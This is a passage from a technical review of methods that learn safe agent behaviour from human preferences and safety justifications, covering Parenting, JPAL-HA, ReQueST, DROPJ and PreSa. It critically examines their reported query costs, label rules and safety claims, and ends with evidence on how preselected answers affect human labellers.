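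Reasons helped more here than in the off-road robot study by Nayak and colleagues, where a mathematical penalty did as well without them. One likely explanation is that a reason here directly changes one of seven weights, while a neural network has to learn what a reason such as "smoothness" refers to. With this direct link, however, people can only give reasons that the designer has already built into the reward. Later researchers also collected free-text reasons for driving behaviour.

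### Asking during the drive

The methods so far assume that each person has one fixed set of weights. Bıyık points out that a calm driver may become impatient after another car cuts in, and that a model with fixed preferences treats this change as random error. His thesis proposes a query in several parts. The person first watches a short scene that sets the mood, then chooses between two continuations. The chosen clip continues in two new ways, and the person chooses again. The software learns separate weights for each mood, such as calm or rushed, and how events on the road shift people between moods. Each query gives the person more to watch, but the earlier clips provide context for the later choices that isolated clips lack.

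Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, instead put questions to the person while the car was driving. The car could move left, move right, slow down, speed up or do nothing, and the person chose between two of these actions. In one example, the vehicle ahead is holding the car up and there is no lane on the car's left. Someone in a hurry would move right and overtake, while a more cautious person would slow down.

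Before the drive, the software learned how valuable each action is for many kinds of driver. During the drive, it calculated how much better its next action would be, on average, if it had the person's answer. It asked only when this value exceeded a threshold. In a hypothetical case with two equally likely kinds of driver, overtaking is worth 10 to the hurried driver and 2 to the cautious one, while slowing down is worth 4 and 9. Without an answer, slowing down is the better choice, averaging 6.5. With a reliable answer, the software can pick the right action for either driver and average 9.5, so the question is worth 3. The question would be worth nothing on an empty road, where both drivers want the same thing.

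Under information gain, by contrast, a question can score highly because it reveals a lot about the person, even if the answer makes no difference to the next few seconds of driving. A lower threshold means more questions, so the designer can balance interruptions against driving quality with a single setting.

Twenty-two people tried the system through a web page. They stated their preferred lane and speed and which of the two mattered more. They then supervised five drives with each of three methods, in random order and without knowing which method was in use. With the random method, questions appeared at arbitrary moments. With the uncertainty method, they appeared when the software had an uncertain estimate of how well its best action would turn out. After each method, people rated five statements from 1 to 7.

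| | Value of the answer | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked at important decision points | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Offered reasonable options | 4.95 | 4.82 | 3.41 |
| Questions intelligently timed and picked | 4.86 | 4.27 | 3.55 |
| Adapted to my preferences over time | 5.32 | 5.05 | 4.23 |
| Drove the way I wanted | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |
| Average number of questions | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
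| Same question as one step earlier | 0.00 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
| Difference from preferred speed (%) | 7.94 | 14.7 | 11.3 |
| Share of time in preferred lane | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The method of Myers and colleagues had the best average on every measure. It was significantly better than random timing on all five statements, but significantly better than the uncertainty method only on the rating for important decision points. Lane-keeping was similar for all three methods, though the number of participants was small.

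The comparison with the uncertainty method is hard to interpret because more than 80% of that method's questions repeated the one just before, which would annoy people whatever the timing. A simple rule against repeats might have removed much of the difference, so the study gives better evidence against asking at random than for this particular way of choosing when to ask.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the person answers immediately, which may not be realistic in city traffic. They suggest predicting several steps ahead to give the person more time. They also didn't measure how tiring or distracting the interruptions were. The person can only pick one of two actions, so they can't warn that an action is unsafe.

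## A preference with a warning in a grid world

*How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022) gave people a way to warn about unsafe actions in a much simpler task than driving. An agent has to cross an island to reach a goal square. The island is a grid world, a small board on which the agent moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time. Stepping into the water counts as a death and ends the attempt. Training continues until the agent has found the fastest route, and the aim is to have as few deaths as possible during training.

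Their algorithm is called JPAL-HA, short for Justified Human Preferences for Active Learning with Hypothetical Actions. It builds on an earlier algorithm called Parenting.

### Questions before and after an action

In *Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019), people give feedback in two ways, loosely modelled on how parents stop a toddler from doing something dangerous and how they talk to older children about their past behaviour.

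Before each step, the software pauses to ask a question with probability pᶠ, where p is a setting between 0 and 1 and f is the number of questions it has already asked in the same surroundings (the four neighbouring squares). In new surroundings f is 0 and the probability is 1, so the agent never makes its first move there without approval. After five questions, the probability falls to 3% with p = 0.5 but is still 95% with p = 0.99.

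The question offers two different actions. The person picks one, or answers "either" if both are equally good or "neither" if both are too dangerous. After "neither", the software draws a new pair. Frye and Feige note that the options have to be actions a person can understand. On the island, "left" or "up" is enough, but they suggest that a more complex system could show a video forecast of each action.

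When the software doesn't ask, it sometimes records what the agent does. It later shows the person two recordings that start from the same position and asks which is better. One shows the agent's top-ranked action, and the other shows a different action.

Frye and Feige trained an agent on the island 1,000 times with each of four methods. The table shows the averages per training run.

| Method | Deaths | Questions before an action | Questions afterwards |
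|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Questions afterwards only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Both kinds, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Both kinds, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

With about fifty questions, the agent died 47 times when all the questions came afterwards and less than once when they all came beforehand. It also made more exploratory moves when they all came afterwards, which may have caused some of the deaths, but the difference is so large that the timing of the questions must matter a great deal. A program answered every question in place of real people. Its answers were always correct, an assumption that Frye and Feige say future tests should drop.

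The answers train the policy directly, without a reward model. One reason is that an agent that learns from a reward model keeps trying dangerous actions while it searches for high scores. The other is that comparisons of clips of equal length can't show whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step, and that constant can change the best behaviour. Suppose reaching the goal adds 1 to the total reward and causing irreversible damage subtracts 1. A careful route of seven steps then totals 1, and a damaging shortcut of five steps totals 0. If the reward for every step is reduced by 1, the careful route totals −6 and the shortcut −5, so the agent should now take the shortcut.

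An agent that learns directly from single actions can only be as good as the person's judgment of each step. Frye and Feige therefore lengthen the recordings from one step to two, three and four as training goes on, so that the person can see what an action leads to. In a plant-watering test, the programmed parent's own strategy achieved about two waterings per attempt. The agent did far better and came close to the best possible result, but it needed 1,000 questions at each recording length.

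### Adding the warning

JPAL-HA keeps both kinds of question. For each pair of actions, the person says which is better or that they are equal, and also marks "warning" if at least one action leads to a death or "no warning" if both are safe. Kazantzidis and colleagues call the second answer a justification. The warning and the preference together usually identify the deadly action, though the warning alone doesn't. Kazantzidis and colleagues set out the full conversion into labels in their later car-racing paper.

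| Preference | Second answer | Meaning | Label µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | warning | the second action is deadly | 1 |
| First | no warning | both are safe, the first is better | 0.75 |
| Equal | no warning | both are safe and equally good | 0.5 |
| Equal | warning | both are deadly | 0.5 |
| Second | no warning | both are safe, the second is better | 0.25 |
| Second | warning | the first action is deadly | 0 |

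Parenting uses only 0, 0.5 and 1, so it stores the same label whether the rejected action was slow or deadly. To see what the extra values do, write π(first) for the probability that the policy gives to the first action. The training software minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before, but with this prediction:

P(first preferred) = π(first) / (π(first) + π(second))

As with a reward model, a label of 0.75 gives training a stopping point, which it reaches when the first action is three times as likely as the second. With a label of 1, training keeps pushing the probability of the second action towards zero. The software draws the actions for its questions from the policy, so a deadly action also becomes rare in later questions, while a slow but safe one still comes up.

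The extra answer also creates a new way to make a mistake. If a person correctly prefers the safe action but forgets to mark the warning, JPAL-HA stores 0.75, where Parenting would have stored 1. The evidence against the deadly action is then weaker than it would have been without the safety question.

The two rows for "equal" show a limitation of the labels. If both actions are deadly, a label of 0.5 only trains the policy to make them equally likely. It doesn't train the policy to make either one less likely than the safe actions that the question left out. The software stores the warning along with the label, but the loss uses only the label.

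### Follow-up questions about hypothetical actions

A warning triggers follow-up questions about other actions the agent could take from the same square. Kazantzidis and colleagues call these hypothetical actions and took the idea from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2020). In that earlier work, software generated whole stretches of behaviour for people to judge, so that the agent didn't have to try anything dangerous, whereas on the island the software only has to name another direction.

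A follow-up usually needs only a yes or no answer to whether another action would have been safe. Suppose there is water to the left of the agent and below it. The software offers left and up, and the person chooses up and marks a warning. If the person then says that down is deadly and right is safe, the software can infer that up and right are both better than left and down. This gives four full-strength comparisons from one ordinary question and two short ones. Finding out whether up or right is the faster way to the goal would take another preference.

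The follow-ups also make accidents less likely when the agent returns to a square. The software always asks on the first visit, so if the answers are correct, most of the danger comes on later visits, when the agent acts without asking and may pick a deadly action that no earlier question on that square covered. Once a warning has revealed nearby water, the follow-ups cover the remaining directions.

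### Deaths and question counts in simulation

Kazantzidis and colleagues compared Parenting, warnings alone, and warnings with follow-ups, using 1,000 simulated training runs for each and a cautious setting of p = 0.95. The figures are averages per run.

| | Parenting | Warnings alone | Warnings and follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Questions before an action | 26.25 | 31.12 | 25.92 |
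| Questions afterwards | 1.32 | 1.63 | 1.47 |
| Steps taken by the agent | 37.72 | 41.94 | 37.76 |

In 1,000 runs, this comes to about 70 deaths with Parenting, 40 with warnings and 20 with warnings and follow-ups. The difference between Parenting and the full method is statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁵). But Parenting was already very safe here, and most runs had no deaths with any of the methods. The island was also modified, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Frye and Feige's.

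Warnings alone raised the number of questions before an action by 19%. The paper doesn't explain why, but the agent may need more answers about speed because they now carry weaker labels, 0.75 or 0.25 instead of 1 or 0, and training ends only when the agent has found the fastest route.

Adding follow-ups brought the count back to about the level of Parenting, and Kazantzidis and colleagues conclude that the method improves safety without more interactions with the user. That conclusion depends on how they counted the follow-ups. The paper's table has separate rows for questions before and after an action but none for follow-ups, and it is unclear from the text whether the first row includes them. If it does, the follow-ups save more questions than they add. Otherwise, people gave more answers than the table shows, and six uncounted follow-ups per run would cancel the saving of about 5.4 questions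 compared with warnings alone, although a yes-or-no question is probably quicker to answer than a comparison.

This matters because the method's main demand is on people's time, as Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries*, a longer account of JPAL-HA. The count may also understate the time needed in a real application. In the simulation, training stopped as soon as the agent found the fastest route, which the researchers knew in advance. In a real application, someone would have to judge when the agent had learned enough, and might go on answering questions for longer than necessary.

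A designer can trade safety against the number of questions by changing p. With a more relaxed setting of 0.8, and fewer recordings and later questions, the full method needed 24.02 questions before an action instead of 25.92. Deaths rose from 0.02 to 0.13 per run, or roughly one extra death for every 17 questions avoided. Kazantzidis and colleagues call this increase admissible, which may be true for a simulated island, but asking slightly fewer questions would hardly justify a similar increase in risk for a robot that could injure someone.

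### Eight people and a small robot

Eight people then used the full method with the cautious setting to train Thymio, a small mobile robot, on a physical copy of the same island layout. They answered through a keyboard as the robot moved. Training took an average of 5 minutes and 4 seconds (standard deviation 51 seconds), compared with 3 minutes and 45 seconds (standard deviation 46 seconds) when the same people did the task entirely on a computer.

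Kazantzidis and colleagues report a response rate of 5.9 seconds per query. They divided the best time on the computer, 2 minutes and 40 seconds, by 27 queries, assuming that most people could reach that time with some practice. The average times give higher figures.

| Time used | Total | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the computer | 2 min 40 s | 5.9 |
| Average on the computer | 3 min 45 s | 8.3 |
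| Average with the robot | 5 min 4 s | 11.3 |

The study doesn't test the assumption about practice. The best time could belong to a fast participant, since it is 1.4 standard deviations below the average, about where the fastest of eight people would normally be if their times followed a bell curve. To find out whether people speed up with practice, the researchers would have had to time the same people over several sessions. For someone new to the task, 8.3 seconds is the better estimate.

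Even that figure isn't all thinking time, because the total includes the time the agent takes to move. It's also unclear whether the 27 queries include the follow-ups. The queries seem to combine the questions asked before and after an action, since the averages for those two kinds add up to 27.4 in the simulation. If the queries don't include the follow-ups, some of them involved several answers, and people took less than 8.3 seconds per answer.

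Kazantzidis and colleagues also write that answering took minimal cognitive effort. They base this on watching the participants and don't report a questionnaire measuring mental effort. All eight participants used the version with warnings and follow-ups, so the study can't show how much effort these added to a plain preference. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) makes a similar claim about people who are used to giving justifications, citing how little extra time they took in a car-racing task. Time is only indirect evidence of effort, since people can answer quickly while concentrating hard.

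The task was also easy. Participants could see the whole island, every dangerous square was the same colour, and there were only four actions. The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers participants gave or whether the robot ever entered the water, so the evidence that warnings prevent deaths comes entirely from the simulation. In a busier setting, people would need more time to see whether an action was dangerous, and the agent would have to wait for them. In their later paper, Kazantzidis and colleagues list JPAL-HA among the methods that scale poorly to complex environments.

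## Car racing with a list of reasons and a preselected answer

JPAL-HA needs a person beside the agent while it moves. In DROPJ (Dream-World Reward Learning from One-Shot Human Preferences and Justifications), Kazantzidis and colleagues instead show people pairs of clips from a learned simulation of a car-racing game. People judge each pair and say whether safety was the reason for their choice.

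The game shows a car from above on a track that changes with every drive. The software receives only the image and controls steering, gas and brake for 1,000 steps. The researchers compare methods using a score that is never given to the reward model. The car gets 10 points for each new piece of track and loses 1 for each step on the grass or the kerb.

### ReQueST and its generated clips

The baseline for DROPJ is ReQueST, the method of Reddy and Dragan in which software generates the behaviour that people judge. ReQueST first learns from recorded driving how the image changes after each action. It then searches this simulation for four kinds of clip, which Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe as follows:

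- clips on which several reward models disagree
- clips with a high predicted reward, so that a person can catch bad behaviour that the reward model rates as good
- clips with a low predicted reward, which supply examples of unsafe behaviour
- clips unlike any that the person has labelled so far

The person labels every step of a clip as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model learns to predict these labels. In the car-racing game, the labels are worth 10, −1 and 0 respectively. In a simple navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting any, while agents trained on their own recorded behaviour failed 75% of the time. When Reddy and Dragan left out one kind of clip at a time, car-racing performance fell most without the low-reward clips, because the car rarely leaves the road in the other training data.

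A clip that is informative for the software may make no sense to a person. In car racing, the search at first produced incomprehensible clips even when the settings strongly favoured realism. Reddy and Dragan fixed this by starting each clip from a real recorded image and limiting how freely the search could change what followed. But simulated users gave all the answers based on the game's true reward, so the experiments don't show how well people would understand the improved clips.

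### The four steps of DROPJ

DROPJ replaces the search with a person who drives. The researchers built the simulation from 600 drives they recorded while playing the game. One neural network compresses each image into 32 numbers, and another predicts the next 32 from the current ones, the action and a memory of earlier steps. A decoder turns the prediction into an image. The simulation can reproduce the car leaving the road only if some of the recordings show it. For a danger too great to record, such as driving off a cliff, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest recording situations near the edge and treating those as unsafe.

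In the second step, a person drives in the simulation with the keyboard, sometimes steering onto the grass on purpose. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each were enough. The software then cuts 20-step clips from these drives at random, shows them in pairs and asks about each pair. The answers to 500 queries are used to train the reward model in the usual way.

In the last step, a planner uses the simulation and the reward model to drive the car in the actual game. It tries 15 action sequences in the simulation, each 15 steps long, and adds up the predicted rewards for each. In the paper's example, steering hard right throughout totals −1.55, while steering right for one step and then going straight totals 0.80, the highest of the 15. The car carries out the first four actions of that sequence, and then the planner starts again.

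Letting a person drive saves a lot of waiting. ReQueST needed 3 minutes and 14 seconds to generate each 50-step clip. The paper's text says its highest-scoring model took 2,205 labels, or 45 clips, so the person would have waited 145 minutes. A table in the same paper gives 3,675 labels for ReQueST's best model, which would mean 75 clips and about 242 minutes. The figures may differ because the model in the text was selected by return (the total game score) alone, and the one in the table by return and grass driving together. Either wait is far longer than the five minutes of driving. When Kazantzidis and colleagues kept ReQueST's step-by-step labels but took the clips from a person's drives, the car also scored higher at every number of labels they tested.

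The five minutes don't include the original recordings, which the method assumes already exist. If each recorded drive also took about 30 seconds, recording 600 would take five hours. Fewer may be enough, since the car still mostly kept to the road with a simulation learned from 25 recordings, though performance collapsed with 10.

Choosing clips at random also makes it harder to catch the reward model's mistakes early. ReQueST's high-reward clips show the person what driving the reward model currently scores highly, so the person can spot mistakes before the car drives. In DROPJ, the person sees pieces of their own driving and answers everything in advance. The Pong agent that learned to play endless rallies in 2017 was also trained only on answers collected at the start.

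### Two screens and their clicks

On the screen with one safety reason, the person first judges whether the left clip is safe, then whether the right clip is. The person chooses between left, right and "equally" only if both are safe. For the pair in which one car has barely moved and the other has taken a bend, the answers are Yes, Yes and Right.

The other screen is for a harder version of the game with other cars and potholes, which the paper calls chuckholes. The person picks the most serious problem in the pair of clips from a list of reasons (Car, Chuckhole, Grass and the preselected Default), and then picks the better clip. In one example, the left car passes another vehicle safely, while the right car gets past but hits a pothole. The correct answer is Chuckhole and Left.

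Each answer counts as one click in the table. The last column is for a hypothetical version of the list with nothing preselected. A plain preference always takes one click.

| What the clips show | One safety reason | List with Default preselected | List with nothing preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| One unsafe | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both unsafe | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Reporting an unsafe clip shortens the query when the screen has separate safety questions. With the list, reporting a safety problem takes two clicks and not reporting it takes one. The list therefore adds work to the answers that matter most for safety, and a person in a hurry can finish fastest by leaving it untouched.

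Kazantzidis and colleagues timed the plain preference screens and the screen with one safety reason. The figures are average seconds per query for each of the two people who labelled clips.

| Screen | First labeller | Second labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 7.09 | 6.39 |
| Left, right or equally | 7.36 | 7.48 |
| Safety questions, then preference if both are safe | 7.88 | 8.09 |

They conclude that reasons add less than a second per query and take only slightly more effort. This holds for the first labeller, but the second took 1.7 seconds longer with the safety questions than with the two-button screen. The times varied from query to query, with standard deviations of about 5 to 7 seconds. With 500 queries per screen, the half-second difference between the last two rows for the first labeller could be due to chance. The average also depends on the clips, because labellers skip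 the third question when a clip is unsafe. Someone judging mostly safe driving would answer all three questions nearly every time.

The paper gives no times for the list, so the time saved by preselecting Default can only be estimated roughly. The safety questions added one or two clicks and about half a second per query. If the click saved by preselecting Default also takes half a second, the total saving would be at most 13 minutes over the 1,500 queries used for the track with potholes and cars. Answering those queries at 7.88 seconds each would take more than three hours.

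### How a reason becomes a label

Each reason has a weight above 0.5 and at most 1. For each pair of clips, w is the weight of the most severe reason that applies. The label µ is w if the person prefers the left clip, 1 − w if they prefer the right one, and 0.5 if they choose "equally". The code repository *DROPJ*, by ilkaza, lists suggested weights of 1 for potholes, 0.95 for grass and 0.75 for Default when avoiding potholes has priority.

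| Left clip | Right clip | Answer | µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a car safely | Passes it but hits a pothole | Chuckhole, Left | 1 |
| Drives onto the grass | Stays on the road | Grass, Right | 0.05 |
| Drives onto the grass | Hits a pothole | Chuckhole, Left | 1 |
| Gets further on the road | Gets less far on the road | Default, Left | 0.75 |
| Drives onto the grass | Drives just as far onto the grass | Grass, Equally | 0.5 |

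In the third case, two reasons apply, but only the more severe one counts. The label is the same as in the first case, even though the left car has gone off the road.

The screen with one safety reason uses weights of 1 for safety and 0.75 for everything else, so the car on the bend gets µ = 0.25 instead of the 0 that a plain preference would give. But when both clips are unsafe, the screen records them as equal, and the person isn't asked which is better. If one car touches the kerb for an instant and the other crosses the grass for the whole clip, the pair gets a label of 0.5, which trains the reward model to give both clips the same total reward. JPAL-HA also recorded two deadly actions as equal. On the list screen, a person can choose Grass and still prefer the clip with the smaller mistake.

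The reward model receives only the label, not the reason, so a screen with buttons for "slightly better" and "much better" could produce the same five labels with a single click. But asking about safety gives people a definite rule for what counts as a large difference.

### What the weights do and what the theorem proves

For a reason with weight w, training tries to make the preferred clip's total higher by ln(w / (1 − w)).

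| Weight | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target difference | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 | no upper limit |

The step from 0.98 to 1 looks tiny but removes the limit altogether.

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem stating that reward models learned with safety reasons prioritise safe behaviour over other objectives. Their proof is that safety labels are further from 0.5 and therefore pull harder on the reward model. This is correct at the start of training, when the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. The pull is the distance between prediction and label, so it is 0.5 for a label of 1 and 0.25 for a label of 0.75. Later the order can reverse. Once the model gives a safe clip a 90% chance of being preferred over an unsafe one, that answer has a pull of only 0.1, while a default answer that the model still predicts at 50% has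 a pull of 0.25.

Even a reward model that meets every target can score an unsafe drive above a safe one. For example, if the car gets further in each of four safe clips and each step up has a label of 0.75, the fastest clip's total reward is 3.3 higher than the slowest's. A fifth clip is as fast as the fastest but touches the grass, and with a safety weight of 0.95 its total is 2.9 lower than that of its safe counterpart. That is still about 0.4 higher than the slowest safe clip, so a planner choosing between those two would drive onto the grass. An answer comparing that pair would help correct the error, but the software draws pairs at random and the person may never see it. A weight of 1 makes the problem less likely, but the reward difference between the safe and unsafe clips is still finite whenever training stops. The theorem therefore establishes a stronger pull towards safety at the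 start of training, but does not guarantee safe behaviour.

The researchers also trained cars with 16 combinations of weights on the track without obstacles. These are five of them.

| Default weight | Safety weight | Mean return | Steps on grass or kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,423 | 6.3% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 1,332 | 11.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1,082 | 21.4% |
| 1 | 0.75 | −689 | 78.8% |

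The first row is equivalent to a plain preference with an "equally" button. Reducing the default weight to 0.75 kept the car off the grass but lowered the return by 13%. The car slowed down for bends that the other cars sometimes cut. For comparison, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with access to the game's score reached about 2,800, but only after thousands of unsafe steps in the game itself.

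In the third and fourth rows, the safety weight is higher than the default weight, as the theorem requires. Both cars still spent more time on the grass than the car in the first row, which doesn't meet that condition. A designer who followed the theorem but chose weights of 0.9 and 0.75 would have got a worse driver than by not distinguishing between reasons. Giving safety full weight mattered at least as much as the gap between the two weights.

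Return (p = 0.0058) and grass driving (p = 0.0215) both differed by a statistically significant amount between plain preferences and preferences with reasons. Each method was tested on ten drives with a reward model trained on one person's answers. The tests therefore show that these particular cars drove differently, but give little evidence about whether other people's answers would lead to the same result.

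### Potholes and other cars

When each reason has its own weight, a designer can try to make the car more careful about one danger than another. On the track with potholes, Kazantzidis and colleagues started from weights of 0.75 for Default and 1 for both grass and potholes. This car was safer than one trained with all weights at 1, and it also had a higher return, because potholes slow a car down. Lowering the pothole weight to 0.95 made the car drive on grass less but hit more potholes. Lowering the grass weight to 0.95 instead had the opposite effect, and the car kept well away from potholes even if it had to leave the road.

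Adding other cars made the weights harder to interpret. A default weight of 0.75 then led to fewer collisions than a weight of 1, but to more potholes and more driving on grass. According to the paper, this is because people also dislike clips in which the car heads towards an obstacle without reaching it. Nothing unsafe happens within the 20 steps, so the reason for this preference is Default. Lowering the default weight therefore weakens these early warnings as well as the preference for speed. The problem lies in the catch-all category, which mixes near misses with progress. A separate reason for near misses could keep the two apart, but it would give people another category to judge.

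For this reason, the researchers kept the default weight at 1 in most of the remaining tests and lowered individual safety weights to 0.98. The theorem and the original label rule both require the default weight to be the lowest, so neither covers these settings, but the settings still changed the car's behaviour. With the weights for potholes and cars at 0.98, the car almost never drove on grass but hit more potholes and cars. With only the grass weight at 0.98, it hit very few potholes and no cars.

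Lowering only the weight for cars to 0.98 made the car collide with other cars more often, as expected, but it also hit slightly more potholes, although their weight hadn't changed. The collisions often pushed it into a nearby pothole. Kazantzidis and colleagues call this the carry-over effect, and it was clearer when they lowered the car weight to 0.75. In a different test, with the pothole weight at 0.75, the car steered safely past another vehicle but failed to plan for the pothole behind it. Each danger has a separate weight, and a person can choose only one reason per pair from the list, so they can't record that one accident led to another.

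### What happens when someone overlooks Default

The paper doesn't compare the preselected answer with a list with nothing preselected, or report how often the labeller changed Default to something else. The effect of an overlooked Default on a label can still be calculated. Suppose the labeller correctly prefers the left clip because the right car hit a pothole, but leaves Default selected.

| Default weight | Pothole weight | Correct µ | µ with Default left in place | Effect on the lesson about potholes |
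|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | weaker |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | stronger than intended |

With a default weight of 0.75, the overlooked answer initially pulls half as strongly as the correct one. Once the reward model gives the safe clip more than a 75% chance of being preferred, the overlooked answer pulls the two totals back together, working against the answers that people marked correctly.

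If people overlook a share q of the potholes, the labels for these pairs average 1 − 0.25q. For otherwise identical pairs, the difference between the totals settles at

ln((1 − 0.25q) / 0.25q)

With q = 20%, the average label is 0.95 and the difference is 2.9. This has the same effect as lowering the pothole weight from 1 to 0.95, which made the car hit more potholes in the experiment. So if people reliably notice grass but leave Default selected for one pothole in five, the car will probably become less careful about potholes, even though every preference was correct.

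When all weights are 1, an overlooked Default doesn't harm the label, but only because the reasons then don't affect training. In the last row, the designer has deliberately made potholes count less than grass, and people who ignore the list undo that decision.

A list with no preselected answer would force people to choose a reason, although a careless person could still click Default every time. Evidence of how often people leave a wrong answer in place has to come from experiments on prefilled answers in other tasks. A direct test in car racing should be fairly easy to set up, because the ilkaza repository has a separate script for each of the two screens and links to the collected data and trained models.

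### Wrong answers and a second labeller

To test the effect of mistakes, Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted some of the stored answers for the track without obstacles, starting with 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road. The car trained with reasons lost less performance than those trained with plain preferences, and it still hardly touched the grass. With reasons, an error in such a pair can only move the label between 0.25 and 0.75, whereas with plain preferences an error can move the label from 0 to 1.

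Errors in critical queries, where at least one clip is unsafe, did much more damage. With reasons, the car tolerated some error, up to about 10%, but every version eventually failed. These are the queries that need an extra click on the list screen. However, the test used the screen with separate safety questions, so it doesn't cover an overlooked Default.

A second person with the same level of experience answered all the queries on that screen. The two disagreed on 2% of critical queries and 23% of the others, excluding pairs that either skipped. Most disagreements were about visual glitches in the simulation or ambiguous clips, such as a narrow turn compared with a wide one. The car trained on the second person's answers had a mean return of 2,086 and never drove onto the grass.

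This pattern suits the label rule well, because people disagreed most where the labels are weakest. But 2% may be too low an estimate for everyday use. The skipped pairs probably include some of the hardest cases, and a labeller who knew the game less well might draw the line between road and grass differently. All the evidence on agreement comes from two people, and nobody repeated the test with the list, where labellers could also disagree about which danger was more serious.

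### Safety answers as a constraint

A designer can ask people about safety separately from preference. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, do this with PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment). People say which clip does the task better and whether each clip is safe. PreSa trains the policy directly from these answers, without a reward model.

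It gives each clip a score that is high if the policy being trained is likely to take the actions in the clip, compared with a policy that simply imitates the recordings. The software compares this score with the average over all clips and converts it into a probability that the clip is safe. Training then looks for the policy that

- fits the preferences as well as possible
- gives the correct safety answers an average probability of at least δ

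Training keeps increasing the weight of the safety answers while the policy falls short of the required level, δ. A DROPJ designer must set the relative weight of safety and progress in advance, whereas a PreSa designer sets δ and lets training adjust the weight. In a simulated task with a rolling ball, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the safety cost from 1.94 to 0.09 (1 or less counts as safe) and the reward from 0.35 to 0.19.

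The constraint doesn't guarantee safety either, because it applies to the average over recorded clips and doesn't directly limit what the policy does in new situations. In one of the other simulated tasks, the cost remained at 3.78.

Gong and colleagues also collected human answers about simulated driving at an intersection and on a U-turn. Labellers judged task completion, safety and overall preference in separate runs, so that one judgment would influence the others less. Evaluators who didn't know which method they were watching rated 87% of PreSa's drives at the intersection and 83% of those on the U-turn as safe. For a policy trained only on overall preferences, the figures were 80% and 73%. With 30 drives per method and task, these gaps are two or three drives, so they could be due to chance.

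PreSa also asks which of two unsafe clips did the task better, a question that the DROPJ screen with one safety reason leaves out. In a test with synthetic answers, PreSa failed to learn safe behaviour after Gong and colleagues removed all pairs in which both clips or the preferred clip were unsafe. Having fewer answers may explain some of the decline, since unsafe clips made up most of the data in several tasks. Still, the result suggests that DROPJ loses useful information when it records two unsafe clips as equal. Collecting that information takes more work, because PreSa needs three answers for every pair and people have to watch the clips again for the safety questions. The DROPJ screen needs only two answers whenever a clip is unsafe.

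## What preselected answers do to accuracy and effort

A preselected answer, such as the Default reason in the car-racing game, saves a click whenever it is right. It can also change what people answer, because keeping it takes no effort and may feel like following a recommendation. The evidence here comes from related tasks, in which people checked labels on text and tables, drove in a simulator or trained a virtual dog.

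Several of the studies concern pre-annotation, where software fills in a label for each item and a person checks it. These labels vary from item to item, whereas a preselected button is usually the same on every query. People can therefore learn to expect it, and it is wrong exactly when something less common happens.

### Checking figures from company reports

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowd workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a sentence giving one emissions value "according to the AI". Workers clicked Correct or Incorrect. The researchers, not an AI, wrote the values so that they could control which ones were wrong.

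Each participant checked ten tables, with one value to check per table. For half of the participants, the first three values were all right, and for the other half they were all wrong. Four of the remaining seven values were wrong, and the results count only these seven. The researchers also varied how much work it took to reject a value. Some participants only had to click Incorrect, while others also had to find the right value in the table and type it in. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus by being among the most accurate 10%. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI.

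| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Having to type in the right value leads to fewer corrections | held |
| Three right or three wrong values at the start affect later missed and needless corrections | did not hold |
| Attitudes to AI affect accuracy and the number of corrections | held |
| A bonus for accuracy makes people more accurate | did not hold |

People who had to type in a value accepted more wrong values, but they also rejected fewer right ones. The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to click Incorrect, whether or not the value was wrong. Overall, those who had to type were slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%), but Beck and colleagues found no difference after adjusting for age, attitudes, time spent and other characteristics.

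One table may have made this reluctance look more useful than it was. Its value was right, but only 21% of people accepted it, because checking it required specialist knowledge of emissions accounting. Someone who clicked Correct just to avoid typing would have been right by luck.

Overall accuracy also gives missed and needless corrections equal weight. On a feedback screen for a car, a missed correction can hide a collision, while a needless one makes the car a little too cautious. Asking for details only after someone reports a problem discourages reports, as the typing did, and so makes missed corrections more likely.

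People caught some types of error much more often than others. They corrected 82% of values with a wrong digit and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. When the value was in the right place but broke one of the rules on the screen, they corrected only 31%. Response times did not reveal missed errors, because people spent about 55 seconds on a screen whether the value was right or wrong, and whether or not they judged it correctly.

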